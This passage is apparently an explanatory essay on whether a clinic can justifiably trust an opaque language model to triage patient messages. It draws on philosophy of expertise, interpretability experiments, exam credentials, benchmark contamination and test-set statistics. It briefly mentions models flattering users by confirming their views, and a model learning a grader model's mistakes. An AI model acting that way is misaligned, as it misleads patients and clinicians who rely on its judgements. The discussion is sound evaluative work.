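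People can use a physical instrument, such as a Geiger counter, without a theory of how it works. Seventeenth-century astronomers improved their telescopes without understanding refraction, and Duede accepts that they were justified, since careful testing can establish the conditions under which a physical instrument works. A simulation's reliability depends instead on mathematical principles that its builders know. With a deep learning model, people know the arithmetic but not what principles, if any, it implements.

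A reliabilist could reply that the telescope example supports relying on a model without understanding it. On this view, if astronomers could rely on a telescope after testing its limits, clinicians can do the same with a model. A model with fixed parameters keeps computing the same function, just as the mercury in a thermometer keeps expanding at the same rate.

Test results generalise further for a thermometer than for a language model. A thermometer that reads correctly at 20 and 40 degrees will almost certainly read correctly at 30. A language model that recognises "chest pain" and "tight chest" may still miss "it's like someone is sitting on me", and there is no scale on which that message lies between the other two. The premise about instruments still holds, though more because language is so varied than because the model isn't a physical device.

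Another part of the premise is out of date, because researchers have now found general procedures in trained networks that people can understand. Duede wrote in 2022 that there was no good reason to think such networks contained any. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes work showing that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, uses the same 28 neurons for several kinds of addition. To find the month eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6, gets 14, and converts that to February. However, addition is far simpler than triage, and a clinic that has only API access to a model cannot look for such procedures.

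A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, knowing that the mathematician has a good reputation and that reviewers checked the proof. Duede thinks this is reasonable only because the chain of trust ends with people who have examined the proof itself. Even if a model has reasons for its outputs, opacity prevents anyone from examining them, so a chain of trust in the model can't end with someone who has.

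The contrast is less sharp than the mathematician suggests, because human experts often cannot state their reasons either. Also, Duede was writing about networks that output a prediction or a category. A language model can write out a proof, which a mathematician can check as they would a colleague's. Duede agrees that opacity stops mattering where people can confirm an output independently. The clinic can often do this, because the evidence for "urgent" is in the patient's message, which a nurse can read.

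To support the premise that reliance is sometimes justified, Duede mainly points to the scientific literature and recent breakthroughs. But breakthroughs are past successes, so if they show that reliance is justified, past success counts for more than the argument allows. If scientists confirmed the breakthroughs by other means, the justification comes from that confirmation, and scientists have always used justification of that kind.

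The best reliabilist reply is that the argument eliminates the familiar grounds one at a time. Grounds that are too weak separately might be strong enough together, as a detective's clues can be even when none is conclusive. Computational reliabilism combines evidence in this way. Durán agrees that reliability is more than a track record and defines it as a propensity to give true outputs across a range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up.

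Doboszewski and Elder apply a similar view to images of black holes, which nobody can inspect up close. They argue that astronomers should trust opaque machine-learning methods only where other methods provide independent checks, and that these checks leave little need to make the opaque methods interpretable.

Duede's own proposal is less developed than the criticism. The new grounds for trust would come from experiments in which researchers change a model's input or one of its components and observe what happens. Duede calls these techniques promising but not yet robust.

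### Whether a track record presupposes understanding

Queloz and Beckmann argue that people who try to judge a model by its record end up asking whether it understands its subject. They imagine a doctor who asks a model about a perplexing case and gets an intriguing diagnosis. The model scores 95% on a medical diagnosis benchmark, but so might a model that relies on superficial cues. The doctor could look at how the model has done on real cases similar to this one. But which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which the doctor is still trying to identify.

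So the doctor has to ask which features of the model would carry over from old cases to a new one. Perhaps its answers depend on the causes of the disease, stay correct when irrelevant details change, or are consistent with its answers about treatment. Philosophers have proposed each of these as a mark of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that someone who avoids the word "understanding" will still need the concept. They use it to mean that the model's internal processes reflect the structure of the subject and reliably control its answers, not that the model has a humanlike grasp of medicine.

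Researchers can sometimes test for such processes. In one experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain in the upper right abdomen. Asked what other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. The researchers found internal activity corresponding to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that fits all these symptoms. When they suppressed that activity, the model's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of a bile duct disorder, the rival diagnosis. The original answer had apparently depended on a diagnosis and not just on words that often occur together. Queloz and Beckmann think this result justifies trust only for that type of diagnosis in that type of case.

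A tool that explains a model may itself be wrong or biased, and people who check it with a second tool need grounds for trusting the second one. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call this problem the transparency regress. The preeclampsia experiment partly avoids it, because the researchers changed the model and saw its answer change. But even defenders of transparency eventually have to rely on a method because it has worked before.

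The doctor's case is also harder than most of the clinic's. Nurses can sort messages into groups such as chest pain, wounds, medication and pregnancy before the model answers, and keep a separate record of its accuracy for each group. They need to understand medicine and the clinic's patients to do this, but not the model. This sorting fails when a message fits no group, or when the groups don't account for something that affects the model, such as spelling mistakes. The argument shows that a single percentage is poor grounds for trusting a model with an unusual case, but not that every user has to examine the model's inner workings.

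### Evidence that connects the model to the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks that problems blamed on a model's opacity often come from a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. Sullivan introduced the term "link uncertainty" for this lack in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2019), which compares two opaque neural networks, one that classifies skin lesions and one that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Dermatologists already have plenty of evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, but nobody has comparable evidence about faces and sexual orientation. Scientists can therefore learn something about skin cancer from the first network, while they are unsure what the second network's success means.

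Sullivan asks whether scientists can understand a phenomenon through a model, while a clinic only wants its queue in the right order. Link evidence still matters to the clinic because it makes it less likely that the model's success depends on an accident of the test data. The link between certain symptoms and danger is well established in medicine, but the link between a patient's symptoms and what the patient writes is weaker. A model that has learned to respond to alarmed language will do well on anxious patients but badly on a stoical patient who describes a heart attack as "a bit of indigestion". The clinic can look for this problem by following up the patients whose messages the model ranked lowest.

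*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) presents an extreme case: two imaginary models that both match a phenomenon on every possible input, though only one has the same internal structure as the phenomenon. Measuring their outputs cannot distinguish them, and neither can measuring how accurately an explanation describes each model. The difference is crucial to a scientist who wants to know how the phenomenon works, but it would not matter for triage, since both models would put every message in the right place. However, the clinic can never test every possible message, and evidence about what the model responds to is better than no evidence about the untested ones.

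### Users, stakes and the people affected

The same output can lead one user to a correct conclusion and another to a wrong one, as with the rescue robot's "door, 100%" label. Schmidt and Blatt therefore argue that Durán and Formanek were wrong to ascribe reliability to the computation alone, because the nurse's belief depends on both the model's output and how the nurse interprets it. Suppose two clinics use the same model, and at each it leaves 16 of the month's 200 urgent messages at the bottom of the queue. Nurses at the first clinic know this happens, so they read the bottom of the queue carefully and find 15 of the 16. Nurses at the second assume that the bottom of the queue is safe, so they skim it and find six. The first clinic recognises 199 of its urgent messages and the second 190.

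Schmidt and Blatt support their view that the required reliability depends on the stakes with an old philosophical example. A driver goes to deposit money at a bank on Friday, sees a long queue and decides to come back on Saturday, remembering that the bank is open then. If missing the deposit would mean a small fine, most people would say that the driver knows the bank will be open. If it would mean disaster, many would say that the driver doesn't know without checking. Philosophers call the idea that knowledge depends on practical stakes "pragmatic encroachment", and some reject it. The clinic can require more reliability when the stakes are higher without settling that dispute, since it already needs stronger evidence before letting a model close messages than before letting it reorder them.

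The independent certifier that Schmidt and Blatt recommend would need what they call a construction model to vouch for a system, which lists the system's main parts and design choices, the problems its developers expect, and what the developers have done about those problems. The certifier might also run something like a clinical trial. In Schmidt and Blatt's view, computational reliabilism therefore still requires some transparency. The certifier needs it instead of the nurse, and can get it only if the supplier cooperates.

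Using a model may wrong the people it affects, even if the model is reliable and its user is well trained. Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing a model's output, but argue that acting on it may also need a moral justification. They discuss COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. A risk score may be accurate for a group of 10,000 prisoners, yet an individual prisoner can't tell the program about special circumstances or argue with it. They hold that a morally serious decision must be open to challenge and that somebody must be answerable for it. A model can't meet either requirement, so organisations have to add human procedures that do.

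The point about arguing with the model applies less well to language models, since a patient who adds "I had a heart operation last month" to a message may well get a different answer. But the patient can't find out why the first message waited six hours, or get an apology from the model. Even if the model is accurate, somebody still needs to answer for the delay.

### What each position would require of the clinic

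| Position | What the clinic would need | Could it get this with an API? |
|---|---|---|
| Process reliabilism (Goldman) | A model that is in fact reliable | Perhaps, without knowing it |
| Computational reliabilism (Durán and Formanek) | Test results on its own messages, comparisons between models, reports of failures elsewhere, and expert review | Mostly, though reports of failures are scarce |
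| Duede | Experiments on how the model behaves, or an independent check of its answers | Yes for checks by nurses; only partly for experiments |
| Queloz and Beckmann | Evidence that sound internal processes produce the triage answers | Only from the supplier or from researchers with access to the model |
| Sullivan | Evidence connecting what the model responds to with real emergencies | Partly, by following up patients |
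| Schmidt and Blatt | Nurses who know the model's limits, a standard that fits the stakes, and usually a certificate | Yes for training and standards; a certificate depends on others |
| Smart and colleagues | A person who answers for delays, and a way for patients to challenge them | Yes |

How much these differences matter depends on the job the clinic gives the model. If nurses read every message on the day it arrives, they check each of the model's answers within hours, and the clinic can meet most of the requirements with its own staff and records. If the clinic wants the model to close messages that no nurse has read, nobody will catch its mistakes on rare emergencies. The clinic would then need evidence about cases its tests have never included, and much of that evidence could come only from the supplier or from outsiders to whom the supplier gives access.

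## How people trust experts who cannot explain their judgements, and how far models are alike

Patients are in the same position as the clinic when a nurse tells them that a symptom can wait until morning. Most could not judge the nurse's reasoning even if they heard it, but they accept the advice, and few people would call that foolish. If it is reasonable to trust experts in this way, perhaps the same grounds can support trust in a model that nobody fully understands.

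### Reasons to think that an expert has reasons

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in papers from 1985 and 1991 that people cannot avoid depending on experts. A layperson has neither the expert's evidence nor the training to assess it. Hardwig therefore called this reliance blind, but held that people can still gain knowledge from it. In *Experts* (2001), Goldman objected that "blind" seems to imply that a layperson cannot be rationally justified in trusting an expert. A patient who lacks the doctor's reasons for a diagnosis may still have other reasons to think the diagnosis is well founded, such as the doctor's licence and long record of successful treatment.

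Hardwig's view was less bleak than the word "blind" suggests. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, quotes a passage from 1985 in which Hardwig accepts that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. Goldman's main contribution was to work out where a layperson could find them. Goldman imagined a novice choosing between two experts who disagree, and listed five possible sources of evidence:

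1. The experts' arguments. The novice usually can't judge the premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't.
2. The agreement of other experts.
3. Appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including degrees and licences.
4. The experts' interests and biases. Goldman cites research on published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies that non-profit organisations had funded, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies had funded.
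5. The experts' track records.

Goldman thinks the track record may be the best of these. He argues that novices can count some of an expert's past successes because many answers that only experts could know at first become obvious later. In 2001 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, it may take an expert to judge whether a message is urgent when it arrives, but the answer may be plain to the patient's family two days later.

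The agreement of other experts is worth less than it appears to be if they copy one another. Suppose a doctor is four times as likely to call a rash harmless if it is harmless than if it isn't. A patient who had no idea either way, and hears this doctor call the rash harmless, should now think that it probably is, with a probability of 4/5, or 80%. Then a second doctor agrees. Let H be the claim that the rash is harmless, X the first doctor's belief in H, and Y the second doctor's. Goldman measures the strength of the combined evidence with this product:

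[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

If the second doctor is equally good and judges independently, the second fraction is also 4. The product is 16, and the probability rises to 16/17, or 94%. If the second doctor repeats whatever the first one says, the second fraction is 1/1 and the patient learns nothing new. The fraction is also 1 if the second doctor agrees with the first 80% of the time, whether the first is right or wrong. If the second doctor agrees with 90% of the first doctor's correct opinions and 60% of the mistaken ones, the fraction is 1.5 and the probability rises to 6/7, or 86%.

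### Experts who cannot say how they know

An expert's arguments help only if the expert can give them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but can't explain how. Polanyi called this knowledge tacit.

Professionals often make skilled judgements that they cannot explain. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first say how they did it, but when researchers questioned them closely about particular incidents, they identified a range of cues. Some of these were not yet in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.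 The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme. The nurses' judgements had a sound basis, but anyone who required an explanation before trusting those judgements would have ignored them.

People also give reasons for their choices that have little to do with why they made them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked directly.

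Choosing stockings is a trivial task and the shoppers weren't experts, but Kahneman and Klein report a similar lack of awareness in more serious settings. People who first consider whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 give much higher estimates of the average price than people who first consider $30,000. They also confidently deny that the first number influenced them. Researchers have found large effects of this kind in courtrooms and in property sales.

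Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Klein had studied the successes of people such as firefighters. In 2009 they reported that they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The first is that the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, whether or not the expert can name them. The second is that the expert has had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Experienced fire commanders meet both conditions when they sense that a building is about to collapse. People who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts don't meet the first, so experience doesn't help them much.

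People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling each patient's tongue, without washing in between, which spread the disease and made the predictions come true. A nurse who sorts messages faces a milder problem. The nurse will learn little from ten years of practice about which delays are dangerous if nobody reports what happened to the patients who waited.

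Someone who meets the conditions for one task may not meet them for the next. Auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. One review of research on expertise listed nurses and physicians among both the professions that show real skill and those that perform poorly, depending on the task. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven expertise is the norm. They warn that confidence is a poor guide to where an expert's skill ends, because a mistaken intuition can feel as convincing as a skilled one.

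### Whether outsiders can apply these tests

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that novices need expertise to apply Goldman's tests properly. A well-prepared lobbyist can out-argue a scientist who is right. To judge whether experts agree independently, a novice would have to know how much they ought to depend on one another, and scientists depend on one another a great deal. Even a track record can be hard to interpret. If a mechanic replaces a car's brake pads and the new ones work, the owner knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

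Levy compares the novice to an expert who judges questions outside their own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. Such experts are usually unreliable there, and Levy sees no reason to expect novices to do better. On this view, people do use Goldman's tests, but only to extend trust they already have. For example, whether a patient trusts medical graduates depends on whether the patient already trusts medical schools or thinks they are corrupt.

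The objection is strongest for the public controversies that Levy mostly discusses, such as those over climate change and COVID lockdowns, where people disagree even about what counts as success. Levy accepts that some track records are easy to read, and says that disputes involving such records tend not to last. Much of what the clinic wants to know is similarly easy to check, because hospital records show whether a patient whose message stayed at the bottom of the queue became seriously ill.

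The clinic isn't a novice about urgency, either. Goldman distinguishes the novice's problem from that of experts who assess other experts, since an expert can compare the other person's answers with their own. A nurse does this when reading a message that the model has already sorted. But the same nurse is a novice about machine learning, so Levy's objection applies fully if someone asks the nurse whether the supplier chose good training data.

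### A language model in the expert's place

Arguments lose much of their value as evidence when a language model gives them. Goldman considered quick, smooth replies a doubtful sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. A language model writes fluently whether it is right or wrong. Its stated reasons may not be what produced the answer, though the shoppers' denials show that people have this problem too. Arguments are still useful when the nurse can check them. A model might flag a message and give as its reason that the patient had surgery four days ago and now describes a fever. The nurse can look up the date of the operation and already knows why a fever would matter. If the date is right, the nurse has a good reason to treat the message as urgent, however unreliable the model is in general.

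Agreement between models, like agreement between doctors, is evidence only to the extent that they are independent. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, that overlapping training data may make models behave alike. Ross suggests developing several models with different designs and training data, and checking whether they reach the same decision. This could provide the independence that Goldman's formula requires, but a clinic would have to wait for someone else to pay for the models' development.

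A model has no salary or reputation to protect, but its supplier does, and suppliers publish many of the test results that buyers see. The figures on cancer drugs are a reason to give these results less weight than independent ones. A model can also be biased itself. Marchal and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, list flattery that confirms the user's existing views among the risks of personalised AI. A model with that tendency might rank a message lower because the patient added "I'm sure it's nothing". The clinic can test for this by sending the model the same message with and without the phrase. This test is much harder with a nurse, who would remember the first version.

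Of the sources of evidence, track record carries over best from experts to models, because the outcome of a case becomes known in the same way whether a nurse or a model sorted the message. Levy uses ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, as an example of a system whose success an outsider can easily observe, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all when it breaks down. That is true of breakdowns, but the clinic has more to fear from a plausible "not urgent" label on an urgent message, a mistake nobody will notice until the patient gets worse.

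One part of Goldman's case for track records applies less well to models. Goldman thinks it plausible that if some experts have proved themselves, the people they trained are good too. The nearest equivalent is trusting a supplier's new model because the old one did well. This is weaker evidence, because even models trained on the same data with the same procedure can behave differently on unfamiliar cases, as the Google researchers found with their eye-disease software.

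Kahneman and Klein's conditions can be applied, at least in part, to a model. The first concerns the environment, so the answer is the same for a model as for a nurse, and Kahneman and Klein consider medicine fairly regular. The second concerns the history of learning, where the two differ greatly. A ward nurse often sees within hours whether a judgement was right. A language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote. That text describes far more cases than any nurse will see, often with their outcomes, but the model made no decisions in those cases.

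Suppliers then usually train the model further on feedback about its own answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check each answer immediately, giving the rapid and clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein recommend. Few questions in triage have answers that a computer can check. Suppliers can use people's ratings instead, but these reward answers that the raters liked. Marchal and colleagues describe another method, in which a second language model grades answers against a list of criteria. The first model can then learn the second one's mistakes. Good results in programming are therefore a poor reason to trust the same model with triage. A clinic that uses an API also can't find out how much relevant feedback the model had.

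### Exam scores as credentials

Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement, in which established experts certify that a trainee has mastered their methods and basic facts. A nursing licence requires an exam and months of supervised practice, and a licensing board can revoke it. According to Ross, patients' trust in doctors rests on this kind of credentialing. Patients don't follow the doctor's reasoning, but they know that the institutions around medicine are supposed to keep unqualified people out.

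A language model can complete only the written part of this process. Suppliers often report their models' scores on exam questions written for people, and a model may score higher than most of the nurses who would use it. If the questions weren't in its training data, the score shows that the model can answer questions of that kind. Examiners can conclude much more from a human candidate's score because of what they already know about people.

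A medical exam might contain 200 questions about drugs, symptoms and procedures. It won't test whether the candidate can tell that a parent wrote a message on a child's behalf, or notice that the last line of a message contradicts the first. Examiners don't need to test these skills, because almost everyone who can pass the exam has them. People also find it hard to memorise thousands of medical facts, so a candidate who knows them has probably spent years studying and working on wards, and will have learned a good deal there that isn't on the exam.

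None of this follows for a model. It can describe a rare drug interaction without having dealt with a patient, and it may combine skills in ways that are unusual in people. The same score therefore supports fewer conclusions about a model than about a nurse. People's expertise is patchy too, as the auditors show, but examiners have had generations to learn where the gaps usually are, and they can add a practical test where a written one isn't enough. To use exam scores this way for models, someone would have to check whether models with higher scores also make fewer mistakes on real messages.

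Ross is hopeful that institutions could develop a credential for AI, and points to standards work by bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. But Ross admits that people learned to trust credentials only by seeing them work over a long period, and that AI has no such history. Ross tentatively proposes counting epochs, which are complete passes through a model's training data, instead of years. This would not solve the problem, because each additional epoch repeats the same examples, whereas licensed doctors kept treating new patients, and the licensing rules changed because some of those patients were harmed.

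### What people conclude from a few answers

Many people judge a model by trying it out, much as they would judge a new colleague in the first week. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied the conclusions people reach this way. They collected 18,972 examples by asking online participants how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly, then showing them how a model had answered a different question and letting them revise their estimate. The survey didn't name any model. Its 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks and covered subjects such as mathematics, literature, law and business.

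For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change people's expectations about the other. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages, and after each stage they trained BERT, an early language model, to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. In a final set of 492 pairs, chosen to include many that would change people's minds and many that wouldn't, 43% did. BERT could also predict which new pairs would change people's minds, so people's expectations about language models evidently follow consistent patterns. It made these predictions better than larger and more recent models did.

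Vafa and colleagues then compared those expectations with what various models could do. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes mattered little, but worse when mistakes mattered a lot. In the second case, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a less capable one on the questions people would choose to give it, because a few good answers had made people overconfident in it.

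It may seem odd that a better model can give worse results. The researchers write a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

Here f is the model and x is a question. The value of t is 1 if the model answers the question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the question's share of the model's work. A benchmark fixes these shares in advance. In practice, people choose what to give the model based on what they have seen it do.

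Suppose that of the clinic's 200 urgent messages a month, 160 are in English, 30 in Spanish and 10 in Haitian Creole. An older model catches 152 of the English ones but does so badly in the other languages that the clinic leaves those to bilingual nurses, who catch all 40. Together they catch 192. A newer model is better in every language, catching 156 of the urgent messages in English, 27 in Spanish and 4 in Haitian Creole. The staff try it in English and Spanish, are impressed, and let it sort all the messages. The clinic now catches 187 urgent messages, five fewer than before. If the nurses had kept the messages in Haitian Creole, the total would have been 193.

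GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models are far more capable. People have also had more practice with language models since the study and may judge them differently now. The participants saw only one answer before revising their estimates, whereas a clinic can run hundreds of tests. In the example, though, more tests would have helped only if some had been in Haitian Creole. Staff who see a model handle Spanish well may not think to test another language, because a bilingual nurse who was good at one language and useless at the other would usually tell them.

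### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

Hospitals employ nurses who can't fully explain their judgements, so it may seem unfair to reject a model for the same failing. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues reject the assumption that people can effectively inspect human decisions, and argue that many proposed rules would hold machines to a higher standard of transparency than people. Alex John London argued in the same year, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, that medicine has long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. London thinks that carefully testing a model's accuracy matters more than explaining how it works.

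Kahneman and Klein supply some of the best evidence for this side by showing that human judgement can be inconsistent as well as opaque. In one study they describe, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from the results of a personality test. The researcher then built a formula for each clinician, using the weight that clinician gave to each part of the test. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because they applied the same weights every time. A review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, found that formulas and other mechanical methods did better than clinicians in 63, about equally well in 65, and worse in eight.

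These results don't settle how much to demand of a language model. The formulas were simple enough to read and always gave the same answer for the same data, which a language model may not do. The results could equally be a reason to demand more of clinicians. Hospitals already do this to some extent, with second opinions, audits and inquiries after a death.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, also oppose asking for full transparency. They point out that doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work, yet are still responsible for using them properly. They accept computational reliabilism, but add that a justified belief in an algorithm's output doesn't by itself justify acting on it. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby, for example, some doctors might give antibiotics immediately, while others might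 wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and are trying to be safe, so the prediction alone doesn't determine which choice is right.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, gives a reason to treat the scanner and the model differently. In scientific research, no single person can check everything a team produces. Many philosophers hold that such work depends on a demanding kind of trust, in which the person trusted can betray that trust and be held responsible. A scientist who doesn't understand an instrument can trust the people who designed it and do understand it. Koskinen argues, much as Duede did, that there is no such person to trust when a model is too complex for anyone to follow. Scientists can still rely on the model, but only blindly.

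Koskinen accepts that nobody fully understands how human researchers think, including the researchers themselves. But researchers can follow accepted procedures, document their work so that others can check it, and take the blame if they were careless. Koskinen therefore objects less to a model's opacity than to the fact that nobody can take full and informed responsibility for what the model does, including any value judgements built into it.

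When the clinic set the cut-off for its own classifier, it made a value judgement about how to balance missed messages against false alarms, and it could defend that choice to a patient's family. A general model also has such a balance, but nobody at the clinic chose it, and perhaps nobody at the supplier did either. The clinic can adjust the balance through the prompt and name a person who will answer for the result. That person still could not explain why the model ranked a particular message low, whereas a family could at least ask a nurse what had happened.

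Marchal and colleagues require less of the model itself. They want AI agents to be truthful and to acknowledge the limits of their knowledge, and they hold that an agent that reliably does this fills the same role as an honest person, whatever its internal states. This seems right for the accuracy of the queue. But reliable behaviour doesn't give the family anyone to hold responsible, so it doesn't answer Koskinen's objection.

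Ross reports that the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard of transparency for machines. Ross argues that people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, and that they could establish trustworthiness by other means, as they do with experts. But Ross would not allow opaque models everywhere. Where a decision can seriously affect people's welfare, Ross thinks users should first ask whether a transparent process could do the job equally well, and then whether the benefits outweigh the harm if the model fails and the harm from not doing the task at all.

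Ross's questions are more practical for the clinic than a general rule about double standards, because the clinic has a transparent alternative to the general model. Its word-weight classifier catches 184 of 200 urgent messages, with 900 false alarms. If the general model catches 185 with as many false alarms, the clinic has little reason to give up a classifier in which a nurse can read every weight. If the general model catches 196, keeping the classifier would leave 12 more urgent messages at the bottom of the queue every month, and the clinic would need a good reason to accept that for transparency.

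## Building a track record

The clinic can test whether the general model would catch 185 or 196 of its 200 monthly urgent messages. For this it needs messages that the model has not seen before and whose correct labels the clinic knows, and enough of them to support the claim it wants to make.

### Making a private test set

The clinic can draw its test cases from the archive of 20,000 labelled messages, about 400 of them urgent. Staff shouldn't pick the cases by hand, because people remember dramatic cases better than dull ones. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain only about 20 urgent ones, so the clinic should use all 400 urgent messages and a random 1,000 of the rest. It then has to scale the false alarms up to its monthly volume. If the model wrongly flags 90 of the 1,000 ordinary messages, it would flag about 880 of the 9,800 that arrive in a month.

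The old labels came from nurses working through a queue, usually one nurse to a message. For the test set, two nurses should label each message separately, without seeing the model's answer, and a third should settle any disagreements. The clinic should record how often the first two disagreed. If they differed on 5% of the messages, a model that scores 98% may be no better than one that scores 97%, because the gap could come from which nurse's judgement became the final label.

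The test set is hard to keep from the supplier because testing a model through an API means sending the supplier every message. The clinic therefore depends on its contract, which should forbid the supplier to train on the messages or keep them longer than necessary. The clinic can keep the labels to itself and use its own software to compare them with the model's answers.

The clinic should also set aside part of the test set until the prompt is finished. It could use 100 of the urgent messages while writing the prompt and hold back the other 300. Suppose staff try 20 prompts, each of which would miss 8% of urgent messages in the long run. On the 100 tuning messages, the average prompt would miss eight, but if the prompts' errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would typically miss only three by luck. In practice the prompts would miss many of the same messages, so the effect would be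 smaller, but the best prompt's score would still overstate its accuracy. Testing the finished prompt on the 300 held-back messages corrects for this. But if staff then study the model's errors on those messages and rewrite the prompt, the clinic will need 300 new ones for the next test, which take about six weeks to collect.

Another way to get fresh cases is a silent trial. The model sorts each day's messages without changing their order in the queue, and the nurses label them as part of their normal work. Patients wrote these messages after the supplier finished training the model, so the messages cannot have been in its training data.

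### Why public scores are weaker evidence

Public test questions come with no such assurance. Researchers use the term contamination when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. A supplier that collects text from the web may pick up the file of questions, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through the solutions. The questions can also be in the question-and-answer collections that suppliers use for fine-tuning, and some developers may include them on purpose to raise their models' scores. Filters that remove exact copies do not catch paraphrases.

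*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites a 2023 audit of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The audit found significant contamination in more than 16% of MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. New benchmarks soon become contaminated too, because people quickly copy them into repositories and discussion forums.

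In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) measured how much contamination raises a score. They trained language models with one billion and eight billion parameters, deliberately adding translation test cases to the training data. When they added both the original sentences and the correct translations, the larger model's score rose by up to 30 points on a 100-point scale. The inflation was 2.5 times as large as in the smaller model. Adding only the original sentences generally had a smaller and less consistent effect, which is mildly reassuring for a clinic that has to send its messages to a supplier but can keep the labels to itself. Both models were small by current standards and were tested on translation, so the effects may differ in larger models or in triage.

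A model with a contaminated score may have the ability being tested or may only remember the answers, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. The clinic can still use public scores to choose three or four models to test on its own messages.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the general model catches all 300 sealed urgent messages. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, because a model that misses one urgent message in 500 would catch all 300 more than half the time. But the clinic can work out which miss rates the result makes implausible.

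Let p be the true miss rate and n the number of urgent messages. If the model has the same chance p of missing each message, whatever it did with the others, the chance of no misses at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

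p ≈ 3/n

With 300 messages, the bound is 1%. If the true miss rate were any higher, a sample with no misses would occur less than one time in 20. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a particular disaster can rule out only a risk above about 6%.

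| Claim about the miss rate | Urgent messages needed with no miss | Time to collect them | Urgent messages needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 60 | 9 days | 95 |
| Under 1% | 300 | 6 weeks | 475 |
| Under 0.1% | 3,000 | 15 months | 4,750 |
| Under 0.01% | 30,000 | 12½ years | 47,500 |

The last column uses the same calculation with the chance of at most one miss. The clinic can't avoid that column by fixing the prompt after a miss and removing the miss from the record, because the new prompt has no record yet. The 9,800 ordinary messages that arrive each month don't shorten the wait, since they provide evidence only about false alarms. The clinic also has to report false alarms, because a model that flagged everything would never miss an urgent message.

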